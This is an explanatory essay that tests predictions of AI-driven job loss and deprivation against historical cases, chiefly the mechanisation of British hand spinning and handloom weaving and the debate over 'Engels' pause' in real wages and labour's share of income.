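# Historical precedents for technological upheaval, and whether they support predictions of AI-driven deprivation

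## What does AI-driven deprivation mean, and why is history used to judge it?

AI-driven deprivation is the prospect that artificial intelligence will leave large numbers of people without the income or goods they need for an acceptable life. Heads of AI companies, economists and politicians argue about it, usually as part of a wider dispute about jobs, and both sides appeal to history. Pessimists point to the textile workers whom machines ruined in early industrial Britain. Optimists answer that after two centuries of machinery more people have work, at better pay, than ever before. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) traces the worry from Aristotle through Ricardo and Marx to Keynes. The usual term for what people fear is technological unemployment, meaning work lost to machines or methods that need less labour, where replacement work does not appear soon enough or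 nearby.

### Four different predictions

The claim that AI will make people poor may mean that many people will lose their jobs, that real wages will fall, that labour's share of income will fall, or that people will go without necessities. A real wage is pay adjusted for prices. The real consumption wage uses the cost of what workers buy, while the real product wage uses the price of what the economy produces, so the two diverge when, say, food becomes expensive and factory goods become cheap. The labour share is the fraction of national income that workers receive; the rest goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software) and land.

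On a hypothetical island, 100 workers produce 150 baskets of goods a day. Each worker earns one basket and the owners of the land and machines keep the other 50, so the labour share is two-thirds. Half a basket a day is enough for a decent life.

Now suppose that new machines let 80 workers produce the same 150 baskets. Twenty people lose their jobs, but wages don't fall, because the other 80 still earn a basket each. Or suppose that machines on a neighbouring island put 50 people out of work, and they come over looking for jobs. With 150 workers on the same land, output rises only to 180 baskets and pay drops to 0.8 of a basket. Wages have fallen, but workers still receive 120 of the 180 baskets, the same two-thirds share. Finally, suppose that better machines double the output of the original 100 workers to 300 baskets and pay rises to 1.5. The labour share falls to a half, although everyone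 has more to eat than before.

Whether anybody goes hungry is a separate question. The 20 people who lost their jobs to the machines need ten baskets a day between them, and the owners now keep 70. Savings, relatives, charity or a tax could cover that need. If nothing does, the 20 people are destitute even though the island produces as much as before.

By definition, the average real product wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker doubles and the labour share falls by a quarter, pay rises by half. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a modelling paper, splits the effect of AI on wages into a gain from higher output per worker and a loss from the shrinking labour share. For the values its model uses, wages rise while the labour share falls, because output grows faster than pay. This is only a model result, but it shows that a falling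 labour share does not prove that living standards are falling.

### Who predicts what

The best-known warning came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

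Amodei's wording has shifted since. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added wages to the warning, writing that AI might become a general substitute for human labour and create an "underclass" of unemployed or very low-paid people. In May, Lichtenberg reports, he was milder and suggested that when machines do 90% of a job, people may do far more of the remaining 10%. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was writing of "significant enduring job loss" that might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

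He does not predict mass destitution. He expects fast growth to supply the tax revenue for income support, so deprivation would depend on what governments do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's companion page to his essay, sets out plans for unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10% and at unprecedented levels. Relief for basic needs begins at 10%. The page also notes that people may keep their jobs while pay, security and quality decline, which an unemployment rate would not show.

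Other forecasts are starker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects machines to do most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has forecast that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. In a Quinnipiac poll that the Inquirer cites, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

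The standard reply is that new work has always replaced old work. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, answered Amodei within about a week in *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* (2025). He argued that people had adapted to earlier disruptions, and he listed among past alarms a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of American jobs at risk. But Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, so the fact that those jobs still exist does not disprove their estimate. Sam Altman of OpenAI has made the same reply as Atkinson, using the example of a lamplighter who would find today's prosperity unimaginable.

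The reply relies on a much-quoted figure: roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) put it in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. The figure comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which compared successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's own descriptions of their jobs, and recorded which titles appeared in each decade from 1940 to 2018. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, overstates the result as 60% of jobs being in professions that did not exist in 1940. The new titles include fingernail technician and solar photovoltaic electrician, and as Autor and colleagues point out, a new title often marks new expertise within an old activity or a niche that has grown. Less reassuringly, they also found that inventions that automate tasks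 have cut demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the boost from inventions that make workers' output better or more varied has not grown to match.

### How a machine removes work and how work comes back

A bookkeeping firm employs ten clerks to look after 100 clients' accounts, and each clerk spends half the day typing in receipts. The firm buys software that reads the receipts, and it now needs only five clerks for the same accounts. Economists call this the displacement effect, in which demand for labour falls because machines take over tasks that people did.

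The firm's costs have also fallen, so it cuts its prices. Small shops that used to do their own books sign up, and at 140 accounts the firm needs seven clerks. Its old clients spend what they save on things other people make. The firm then starts selling advice on cash flow, a new service that up-to-date accounts make possible. That takes three more clerks, which brings the firm back to ten. The advice is an example of the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

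The firm might not keep ten clerks. With 110 accounts and no advice to sell, it would keep five or six. The more of the job software does, the more accounts the firm needs to keep everyone busy. If software did 90% of the job, the firm would need ten times as many accounts, and there may not be enough demand for that much bookkeeping.

If the firm had recovered through extra customers alone, software would be doing half the work on every account, and its owners would receive part of the revenue that once went to clerks. New tasks, by contrast, always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour in the framework of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). Their paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, applies the framework to industry data and attributes three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement of workers from existing tasks, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks,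 and slower productivity growth. So the balance between losing and gaining tasks has changed within living memory, without advanced AI.

The effect on employment also depends on timing. An established firm can shed work as soon as the software runs, whereas new products need investment, customers and often a new company. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an efficiency gain that arrives all at once cuts hired hours by 4.6%. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

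### The argument from precedent

History enters because nobody can observe the finished effects of AI. Amodei himself says that AI is probably not displacing jobs on any scale yet, and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material effect on American unemployment as of July 2026. Past technologies have run their course. In its hopeful form the argument goes like this:

1. Earlier technologies, from spinning machines to computers, destroyed a great deal of work.
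2. Each time, employment and real wages recovered and then passed their old level.
3. AI acts on work through the same causes.
4. So employment and wages will recover from AI too.

The gloomy form starts from one episode:

1. In early industrial Britain machines replaced skilled workers, and for decades output grew while many workers' pay stagnated or collapsed.
2. AI will replace skilled workers in the same way, on at least the same scale.
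3. So many people face decades of poor pay in a growing economy.

Both need a comparison that is relevant, an outcome that historians actually know, and a reason to think that the same causes operate now.

How relevant a past technology is to AI depends partly on how much of the economy it changed. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, spreads across most of the economy and keeps improving. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts this with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers, and thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology. Schneider and Vipond go further and argue that only the First Industrial Revolution, of about 1750 to 1850, may match what technologists expect of AI, because its machines replaced human muscle and dexterity as AI is meant to replace human thought. They think data from the past half-century would mislead. They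 add that an economist in 1750, even with modern statistics, could not have foreseen the following hundred years. This is a good point, but it also weakens their own comparison, because the First Industrial Revolution may be an equally poor guide to the effects of AI. Choosing which past cases to compare with AI is the hardest problem in the debate.

Judgments about how past technological upheavals turned out depend on the period measured and whose lives are considered. Schneider and Vipond accept that technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed over two centuries, but those later gains did not support a forty-year-old weaver whose trade collapsed in the 1820s. The evidence of hardship is also disputed. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the decades from about 1800 to 1840 "Engels' pause" because British output per worker rose while real wages hardly did. The Economist's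 *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames high food prices more than machines, and notes that employment in Britain rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860.

Advocates of the historical argument most often leave out why the same causes should operate again. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an American free-market think tank, grants that AI is unlike any earlier technology, yet expects the economy to adapt just as it did before. The Economist gives slow diffusion as a reason. It argues that machines have never destroyed jobs faster than workers could move, citing Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5% a year since 1300. American farming fits this well. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that its share of employment fell by 20% per decade from 1880 to 1970, a total loss of more than six-sevenths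 over three or four working generations.

The two sides disagree about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier machines. Amodei accepts almost all of the farming story, including the move of displaced farm workers into factories, but thinks AI will break the pattern. He thinks growth of 10 to 20% a year is possible, several times Gordon's ceiling. He also expects AI to be good at the new jobs that would ordinarily follow. In that case, the bookkeeping firm would use software for its cash-flow advice too, and reinstatement would fail. If he is right, the hopeful precedents are accurate but involve a different kind of machine. Past recoveries are good evidence only while the conditions that produced them still hold, and the episodes in which machines displaced the most work are the place to look for those conditions.

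### The episodes in order

- **1760s to 1790s.** The spinning jenny and its successors mechanise the making of yarn, until then the work of women with hand-driven wheels. Cheap yarn raises the demand for weavers, and their wages rise.
- **1810s to 1850s.** Power looms take over from handloom weavers, who wove cloth on hand-operated looms, usually at home and for payment by the piece.
- **1811 to 1816.** The Luddites, English textile workers, break stocking frames and other machines.
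- **1830 to 1832.** English farm workers mount more than 3,000 acts of arson, machine-breaking and protest, the Captain Swing riots, with threshing machines a frequent target.
- **Nineteenth century.** British machine-made cloth takes markets from India's weavers and spinners, first abroad and then at home.
- **1880 to 1970.** Farm work shrinks steadily in the United States. From the 1910s tractors and motor vehicles also replace the working horse, which had no other trade to go to.
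- **1930.** Keynes warns of technological unemployment as the Great Depression begins.
- **1950s and 1960s.** American commissions debate whether automation threatens full employment, during a period of fast-rising wages.
- **1961 onwards.** General Motors installs the first industrial robot. From the 1970s computer-controlled manufacturing replaces precision production workers, and robots spread through car plants in the decades that follow.

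## What happened to hand spinners and handloom weavers when machines took over their work?

### The hand spinners

Around 1770, women and children in cottages all over Britain made the country's yarn. Merchants delivered wool, flax or cotton and paid them by the piece to draw out the fibres and twist them on a spinning wheel. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people, 8% of the population, did this work. Probably only farming employed more. By the 1830s machines had taken over spinning entirely, which Schneider calls the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined.

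Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians have to estimate their number. Humphries and Schneider describe a method in *Stranded Spinsters* (2018) that divides the weight of fibre Britain processed in a year by the amount one spinner could turn into yarn. This gives more than 500,000 full-time spinners for 1750. Most spinners worked part time, leaving the wheel at harvest and returning to it in winter, so the number of people who earned something from spinning was higher. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), the working paper behind Schneider's article, puts the share at up to 20% of women and children. The historian Craig Muldrew used export values and household budgets to reach a slightly higher total, perhaps 10% of England's population. Both estimates rely on contemporary accounts of a spinner's output, so an error in those accounts would affect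 both.

Machines greatly reduced the labour needed to spin cotton. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Samuel Crompton's mule, which spun many threads at once, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules needed only 300 by about 1795. Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, uses 1,465 newspaper advertisements for machinery to argue that historians have overstated the gain from the first switch to machines, and that more came later as the machines grew larger and faster. Many spinners stood to lose work, since a single handloom weaver could use the yarn of as many as ten of them, as the economic historian Burnette notes.

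Schneider traces the loss through more than 200 written descriptions of work in particular places. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and found plenty of work for women, with spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the condition of the poor, still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Machines had taken over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax came later. By 1834 such places were common. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered questions from a royal commission on poor relief, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 19% (partly the same parishes) reported seasonal work, and 14% reported no work for women.

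Young's places and the parishes of 1834 are different samples, so a change in the mix of places could produce a false trend. Schneider therefore also compares the places that appear in both. Around 1770, all of them had work for women, though it was scarce or irregular in one, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and women's work was scarce or irregular in half of them and seasonal in more than a fifth.

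This is good evidence that women lost work, but weaker evidence of how much of the loss the machines caused. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so nobody can say how many women were out of work, or for how long. Most women combined spinning with harvest work and other jobs over the year, so when spinning went they had no work in the months when farms didn't need them. Grain farms were also hiring fewer people in those decades, which would have led to some of the same replies in 1834. But a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, and the work had vanished from every matched place, which supports Schneider's reading.

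Factories could not replace the lost hand-spinning work. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs created by the new machines employed less than 1% of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Schneider estimates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find some other kind of work. Early mills were also far from most spinners' homes, on fast rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire. They employed many women and children but few men, so a family that moved to a mill might find no work for the father. Many owners took on parish orphans instead. Factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinning had usually brought in, but this did not help women who lived far from the mills, such as farm labourers' wives in Gloucestershire.

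Acemoglu and Johnson take a milder view of this episode. They cite the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that the growing cotton trade soon absorbed anyone displaced by spinning machines, often as weavers. That may well be true of Lancashire, where the looms were, but it doesn't fit the rest of the country. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, pay for spinning in the eastern counties fell from 7 or 8 pence a day to 4 pence over forty years. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed the misery of a Gloucestershire village partly on machinery. He wrote that wool had once come from the blanket town of Witney for the women to spin, but "this work is all now gone".

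Spinners' earnings had been a supplement, but families in low-wage farming counties could not easily do without them, and many fell back on parish relief. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780 but did nothing. *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (Humphries and Schneider, 2021) suggests this was partly because cheap yarn was raising the pay of male weavers. The paper also argues that the loss of spinning helped create the family that lives on a husband's wage. Spinning disappeared before men's wages had risen much, so for many couples this can't have been a free choice, contrary to the usual explanation that wives gave up paid work once their husbands earned enough.

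### How good pay for weavers produced the power loom

The spinning machines at first benefited weavers, because factories produced cheap yarn that still had to be woven by hand. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that Britain had 37,000 cotton weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, the "golden age" of the handloom weaver, he earned on average 93% more than he would have at that ratio, or about a third more than the labourer.

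Allen calculates a weaver's earnings from the price of cloth:

*weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week*

His main example is printer's cloth, a standard cotton fabric sold in pieces 29 yards long. A good weaver sent the shuttle across the loom 100 times a minute while it was running, but he spent about a third of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65 "picks", or passes of the shuttle, per minute. At 47.5 hours a week he finished about two pieces. From 1800 to 1817 a piece sold for about 300d (old pence, 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound) and contained about 189d of yarn, which left 111d for the weaver and the manufacturer to divide. At a price of 245d, with yarn at the same cost, only 56d would have been left. An 18% fall in the price of cloth therefore halves the amount they have to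 divide, which largely explains why weavers' pay could rise and collapse so violently.

High pay gave inventors a reason to replace weavers. Edmund Cartwright began developing a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802, but it wove only 35 picks a minute, little more than half the speed of a good weaver.

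The power loom could still compete because it ran in a factory for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a handloom weaver worked nine and a half, and because the women who operated it earned less than handloom weavers. In 1806 cotton factory workers earned about half as much per week as handloom weavers. The dressing machine of 1803 also helped. It coated the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, so weaving no longer had to stop for this job and one woman with an assistant could mind two looms. At 35 picks a minute each, the two looms made 70, slightly more than the handloom weaver's 65.

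In Allen's cost model, such a factory broke even at 33 picks a minute when cloth sold for 300d, which is close to the speed Horrocks achieved. Allen estimates that without the golden age, with weavers still earning 70% of a labourer's wage, cloth would have cost 245d and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to match that price. Looms didn't reach that speed until around 1820. He concludes that the power loom might then never have been invented, because nobody would have paid for the extra development. His numbers fit a delay of fifteen or twenty years at least as well, although some of the improvements did come from using the early, slow machines.

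Ulster's linen industry offers a rough check on the argument that high wages led to mechanization. A cotton power loom could weave linen with small changes, yet in the 1840s Irish weavers still did it by hand, for about a shilling a day. After the Famine killed or drove out much of the workforce, wages rose and manufacturers began to install power looms. Allen makes a similar argument about spinning, that women's high wages prompted the first spinning machines, but Humphries and Schneider dispute his account of spinners' hours and earnings. The case for weaving is stronger, because several independent sources record the weavers' high pay.

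### The collapse in pay, and whether the power loom caused it

In a wage series for cotton workers that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910, a handloom weaver's weekly pay falls from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust the series for prices and find that real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818 to 1825, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee sat because weavers had petitioned for help, so its witnesses had some reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic observers described the same decline. The decline probably helped persuade the economist David Ricardo that machinery could harm workers.

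Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom and give three reasons why nothing offset its effect. Spinning, the obvious alternative for displaced weavers, was already mechanised. Few new tasks of the kind that revive demand for labour appeared before the railways. And weavers had little power to demand a share of the gains, since fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832 and the law forbade workers to bargain collectively. This lack of power seems less important than the other two reasons. Weavers had no more votes in 1800, when a shortage of weavers let them earn double a factory worker's wage. Even a legal union would have had trouble defending piece rates in a trade that anyone could enter.

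If the power loom caused the collapse, pay should have fallen as power looms spread. The table shows Allen's estimates of looms and weavers alongside Wood's pay series and the earnings of a weaving family of six near Colne in Lancashire. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce both the pay series and the family's earnings.

| Year | Power looms | Power looms' share of cloth | Handloom weavers | Weaver's weekly pay | Colne family's weekly earnings |
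|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | hundreds | 0% | 184,000 | 240d | no figure |
| 1812 | 2,400 | 1% | 208,000 | no figure | 52s (1814) |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 10% | 240,000 | 99d | 23s |
| 1832 | 100,000 | 55% | 227,000 | 75d (1830) | 12s |
| 1845 | 225,000 | 95% | 60,000 | no figure | no figure |

The timing of the fall in handloom weavers' pay doesn't fit well with power looms as the cause. About 85% of the fall between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820, when power looms wove a tenth of the cloth and factories employed 11,000 weavers against 240,000 working by hand. Allen's text puts the collapse in the 1820s, which is too late to match Wood's figures. The number of handloom weavers also grew by 30% while their pay fell by 59%. If machines had been driving out hand weavers, both should have fallen. The likelier cause is that people were entering the trade faster than demand was growing.

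A plain cotton weaver needed little training and a cheap loom, and could work at home. Good wages drew in thousands of people, as the local-history site Cottontown also describes, and many of them were former spinners. This influx would explain why weavers' pay began to fall well before the power loom mattered. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling soon after 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that a handloom weaver earned about 165d a week in 1815, so roughly half of the drop from 240d to 99d came before the Napoleonic Wars ended that year. Falling rates also made weavers work longer, which put still more cloth on the market. They had reportedly worked four days a week in the golden age, but by the 1830s they worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

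Then the war with France ended. The Colne family's earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816, far too quickly for the power loom, which was still rare, to be the cause. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports from 1814 to 1816, so a slump in foreign trade hit weavers directly. Soldiers and sailors also came home in very large numbers, and some must have become weavers. Nobody knows how many, but Wood's count of weavers rose by only 28,000, or 13%, between 1813 and 1820. That increase looks too small to halve pay, and weak demand for cloth probably contributed more to the fall.

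But weavers' pay didn't recover after the slump, and the power loom is the best explanation. Factory weaving jobs tripled from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 in 1824, and the number of power looms grew faster in 1824 and 1825 than at any other time up to 1833. In those two years the Colne family earned 19 shillings, less than in the bad years after the war, and by 1832 it earned 12. Overcrowding and the post-war slump seem to have caused most of the fall in pay up to 1820. The power loom then seems to have kept pay down and pushed it lower, before destroying the trade in the 1830s and 1840s. It may have had some effect earlier, if manufacturers used it as a threat or if factory cloth lowered the price of handwoven cloth too, but there is little evidence to measure that by.

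Historians have also disagreed about when the power loom became cheaper than hand weaving. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that handwork could still compete in one common cotton cloth in the mid-1830s, but John Lyons replied that this calculation wrongly assumed that each factory weaver ran one loom instead of two. An official observer wrote in 1839, in a passage reprinted in *The Industrial Revolution*, that only extremely low wages let hand weavers keep making many fabrics that a power loom could have made. Low wages therefore slowed mechanization, which is consistent with Allen's argument that high wages had encouraged it.

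The British data are poor. Wood's count of handloom weavers stays at exactly 240,000 from 1820 to 1831, which looks like one contemporary estimate repeated. In *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025) describe the evidence on the British case as anecdotal or imprecise, and they study a later case with better records. They followed 1,317 silk-weaving factories in Fukui, Japan, from 1904 to 1914, and compared those that installed power looms with others in the same town or village that did not.

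Fukui's factories with power looms kept their women weavers, hired about 50% more men to look after the machines, and raised adult pay by around 10%, although output per worker had at least doubled. Yet women's employment across the industry fell by 20 to 30% because low-wage factories without power looms closed. Most of those who lost their jobs had worked for competitors of the firms that bought the machines. Lancashire's hand weavers were also competing with other people's power looms, but they usually had families to support, while most of Fukui's weavers were young women who expected to leave within a few years to marry.

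### Why weavers stayed, and what became of their children

Handloom weavers kept weaving for decades on pay that barely fed them. The historian David Landes attributed this to stubborn independence, and E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* describes what they would have given up by going into a mill and becoming "hands". At home the whole family worked together, with children winding bobbins and the wife taking turns at the loom, and they could talk, sing and stop for meals when they liked. Independence surely mattered to many weavers, but it can't be the main reason they stayed before the mid-1820s, when there were hardly any factory weaving jobs to refuse. Mill owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Going back to the land was difficult too, presumably because enclosure had taken away much of the common land.

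Young people went into the mills while older weavers stayed at the loom. An official report of 1840 describes ageing weavers with failing sight, hardly strong enough to throw the shuttle, and with no one to help them because their children had "married and gone away". Allen finds that by the middle of the century a building labourer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver, though the two had earned similar amounts around 1770. Counting handloom weavers along with factory workers, Brown (1990) finds that living standards in the cotton industry improved only in the 1840s.

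Thompson thought that the trade ended mainly by attrition, as weavers died and nobody took their place. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* notes that other historians have contested this, and they are probably right. Wood's count of weavers falls from 188,000 in 1835 to 53,000 in 1847. Even if nobody had joined the trade, old age and ordinary deaths would hardly have removed seven in ten weavers within twelve years, so many must have left for other work. They cannot all have gone into cotton mills, which added only 57,000 jobs in total over the same period.

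Craft bootmaking in Victorian Britain did shrink by attrition. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) tracks the trade through more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared as machines arrived, but working bootmakers rarely lost theirs. Instead, young men stopped learning the craft. Bootmaking also gained 144,000 new jobs in the same period.

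## Did British workers as a whole get poorer during the Industrial Revolution?

The 184,000 handloom weavers of 1806 made up roughly 4% of a British workforce of about 4.7 million, so their pay could collapse without moving the national average much. To judge how workers as a whole fared, historians compare the average real wage with output per worker. They have disagreed about whether workers got poorer since Friedrich Engels, in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. All the main modern estimates show the average real wage rising between 1780 and 1840, by anywhere from 12% to 46.5%.

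### Allen's explanation of the pause

The most quoted figures come from *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and the share of profits in national income doubled. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

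Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. Suppose a village has 100 weavers and 100 looms, and a better shuttle lets each weaver mind two looms. The looms now need only 50 weavers, but 100 want the work, so the loom owners can fill every job without raising pay, and they keep the gain. They spend part of it on new looms. Once there are 200 looms, the owners need every weaver again and have to compete for them, so wages rise. If the number of weavers had doubled in the meantime, the village would have needed 400 looms, and wages would have taken longer to rise.

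In the full model, this result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how much firms change the mix of the two when their relative cost changes. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for 1810, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would lead firms to use only about 2% more capital per worker. The elasticity was low partly because much of the period's investment went into housing and streets for growing towns, where a new job required a house whatever the wage, and partly because most trades still had only one way of doing the work.

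The model also has workers saving nothing, which fits the household budgets of the time, while capitalists and landlords save part of their income:

*investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents*

Allen's estimates imply that investment rose from 7.6% of national income in 1800, when profits were 25.9% of income and rents 18.3%, to 9.3% in 1840, when profits were 38.5% and rents 12.5%. So the shift towards profits paid for the capital that eventually ended the pause in wage growth.

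Allen tested two rival explanations by changing the model's inputs. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he held the population constant, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. But the model matches history partly because he set its parameters so that labour's share of national income fell from 68% in 1770 to 58% in 1860. He counts its match to the timing in between as independent support. If labour's share did not fall, most of the basis for the low elasticity is gone.

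### Crafts's recalculation

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thinks labour's share did not fall. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020; journal version 2022) starts by recalculating the 46%. Crafts finds that Allen's own method, applied correctly, gives 39%, and that newer estimates of national output by Stephen Broadberry and others give 38%. He then compares Allen's wage data, which are among the gloomier available, with the newer output figures. The levels below take 1770 as 100.

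| Year | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1800 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 113.8 |
| 1820 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 115.9 |
| 1840 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 143.9 |
| 1850 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 154.3 |
| 1860 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 164.1 |

Between 1770 and 1820, despite the period's famous inventions, output per worker rose by only 15.9% and the consumption wage by 11.6%. The gap widened after 1820, and by 1840 output per worker had grown 1.6 times as much as the consumption wage since 1770. That is well below the 3.8 times implied by the usual estimates of 46% growth in output per worker and 12% in wages. Crafts finds it most striking how slowly everything grew.

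To find labour's share he starts from 55.8% in 1800, the same figure as Allen, and updates it:

*labour's share in a later year = 55.8% × (growth in the real product wage since 1800) ÷ (growth in output per worker since 1800)*

Each growth figure is the later level divided by the 1800 level. Between 1800 and 1840, the product wage rose from 104.2 to 139.8, a factor of 1.342, and output per worker rose from 113.8 to 143.9, a factor of 1.264. Labour's share in 1840 is therefore 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264, or 59.2%, up from 55.8% in 1800. Using the consumption wage instead gives 51.3%, a fall from 1800.

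The product wage and the consumption wage start from the same money wage, but the first is adjusted for the prices of what workers made and the second for the prices of what they bought. Britain was making more and more cotton cloth and selling much of it abroad at falling prices, while its workers spent most of their pay on food and rent. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840. A mill worker's wage was therefore worth more and more cloth but bought only a little more bread. The product wage is the right one to compare with labour's share, but Allen had to use the consumption wage because nobody had yet published a suitable price index. The consumption wage is still the better measure of how people lived.

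Allen puts labour's share at 44.4% in 1860, while Crafts puts it at 60.2%. Crafts's published levels give 62.1% for that year, but either figure is a rise. Using the consumption wage in the formula still gives 54.8%, so the choice of price index explains only about a third of the gap between Allen and Crafts. Much of the rest comes from the newer output figures, in which output per worker grew by 44% between 1800 and 1860, compared with the roughly 69% implied by Allen's growth rates.

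Allen partly anticipated this objection by also calculating the share in current prices, which needs no price index. He found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But this calculation relies on an older estimate of national income, and most other estimates contradict its result. The table includes two of these, one by the economic historian Gregory Clark and one that Allen published in 2019, based on tables from the period that list how many families belonged to each class and what they earned.

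| Labour's share of national income | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark, 2010 | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Allen, 2019 | 56.6% (1798) | 56.6% (1846) | 55.1% (1867) |

On this evidence, labour's share of national income probably held steady or rose a little after 1800. On Crafts's figures, profits grew from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%, so industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landlords. If labour's share did fall, Crafts's figures date the fall to between 1770 and 1800, when it went from 61.0% to 55.8%, before the power loom and before steam mattered much.

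### Why estimates of the real wage differ

The 12% real wage growth in the standard comparison comes from Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Using Allen's price index raises it to 18%. Over the same sixty years, real wages grew 35.0% in a series by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and 46.5% in Clark's, which is more than output per worker grew. In Clark's view, workers benefited most from the Industrial Revolution.

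Clark and Feinstein differ mainly over prices. Money wages are fairly easy to find in old account books, but nobody recorded the cost of living, so historians have to decide what families bought and what they paid. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen (2007) rebuilt the price index from what he judged the best parts of both men's work and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. He reports that even with Clark's index, real wages still pause and his model still works. He also thinks Clark overstated national income in 1801 by using rents on newly let property, which exceeded average rents during the wartime inflation.

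How to measure prices remains unsettled, because what people bought changed as cotton and imported groceries became cheaper. A family that once spent ten shillings on woollens and later spent five on cotton gained something that a price index based on a fixed list of woollens misses. Sara Horrell's index updates the list as spending changes. According to LSE's *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260–1869* (2024), her index stays close to Allen's and Clark's until the later eighteenth century and then diverges, so the choice of list matters most in the decades under dispute.

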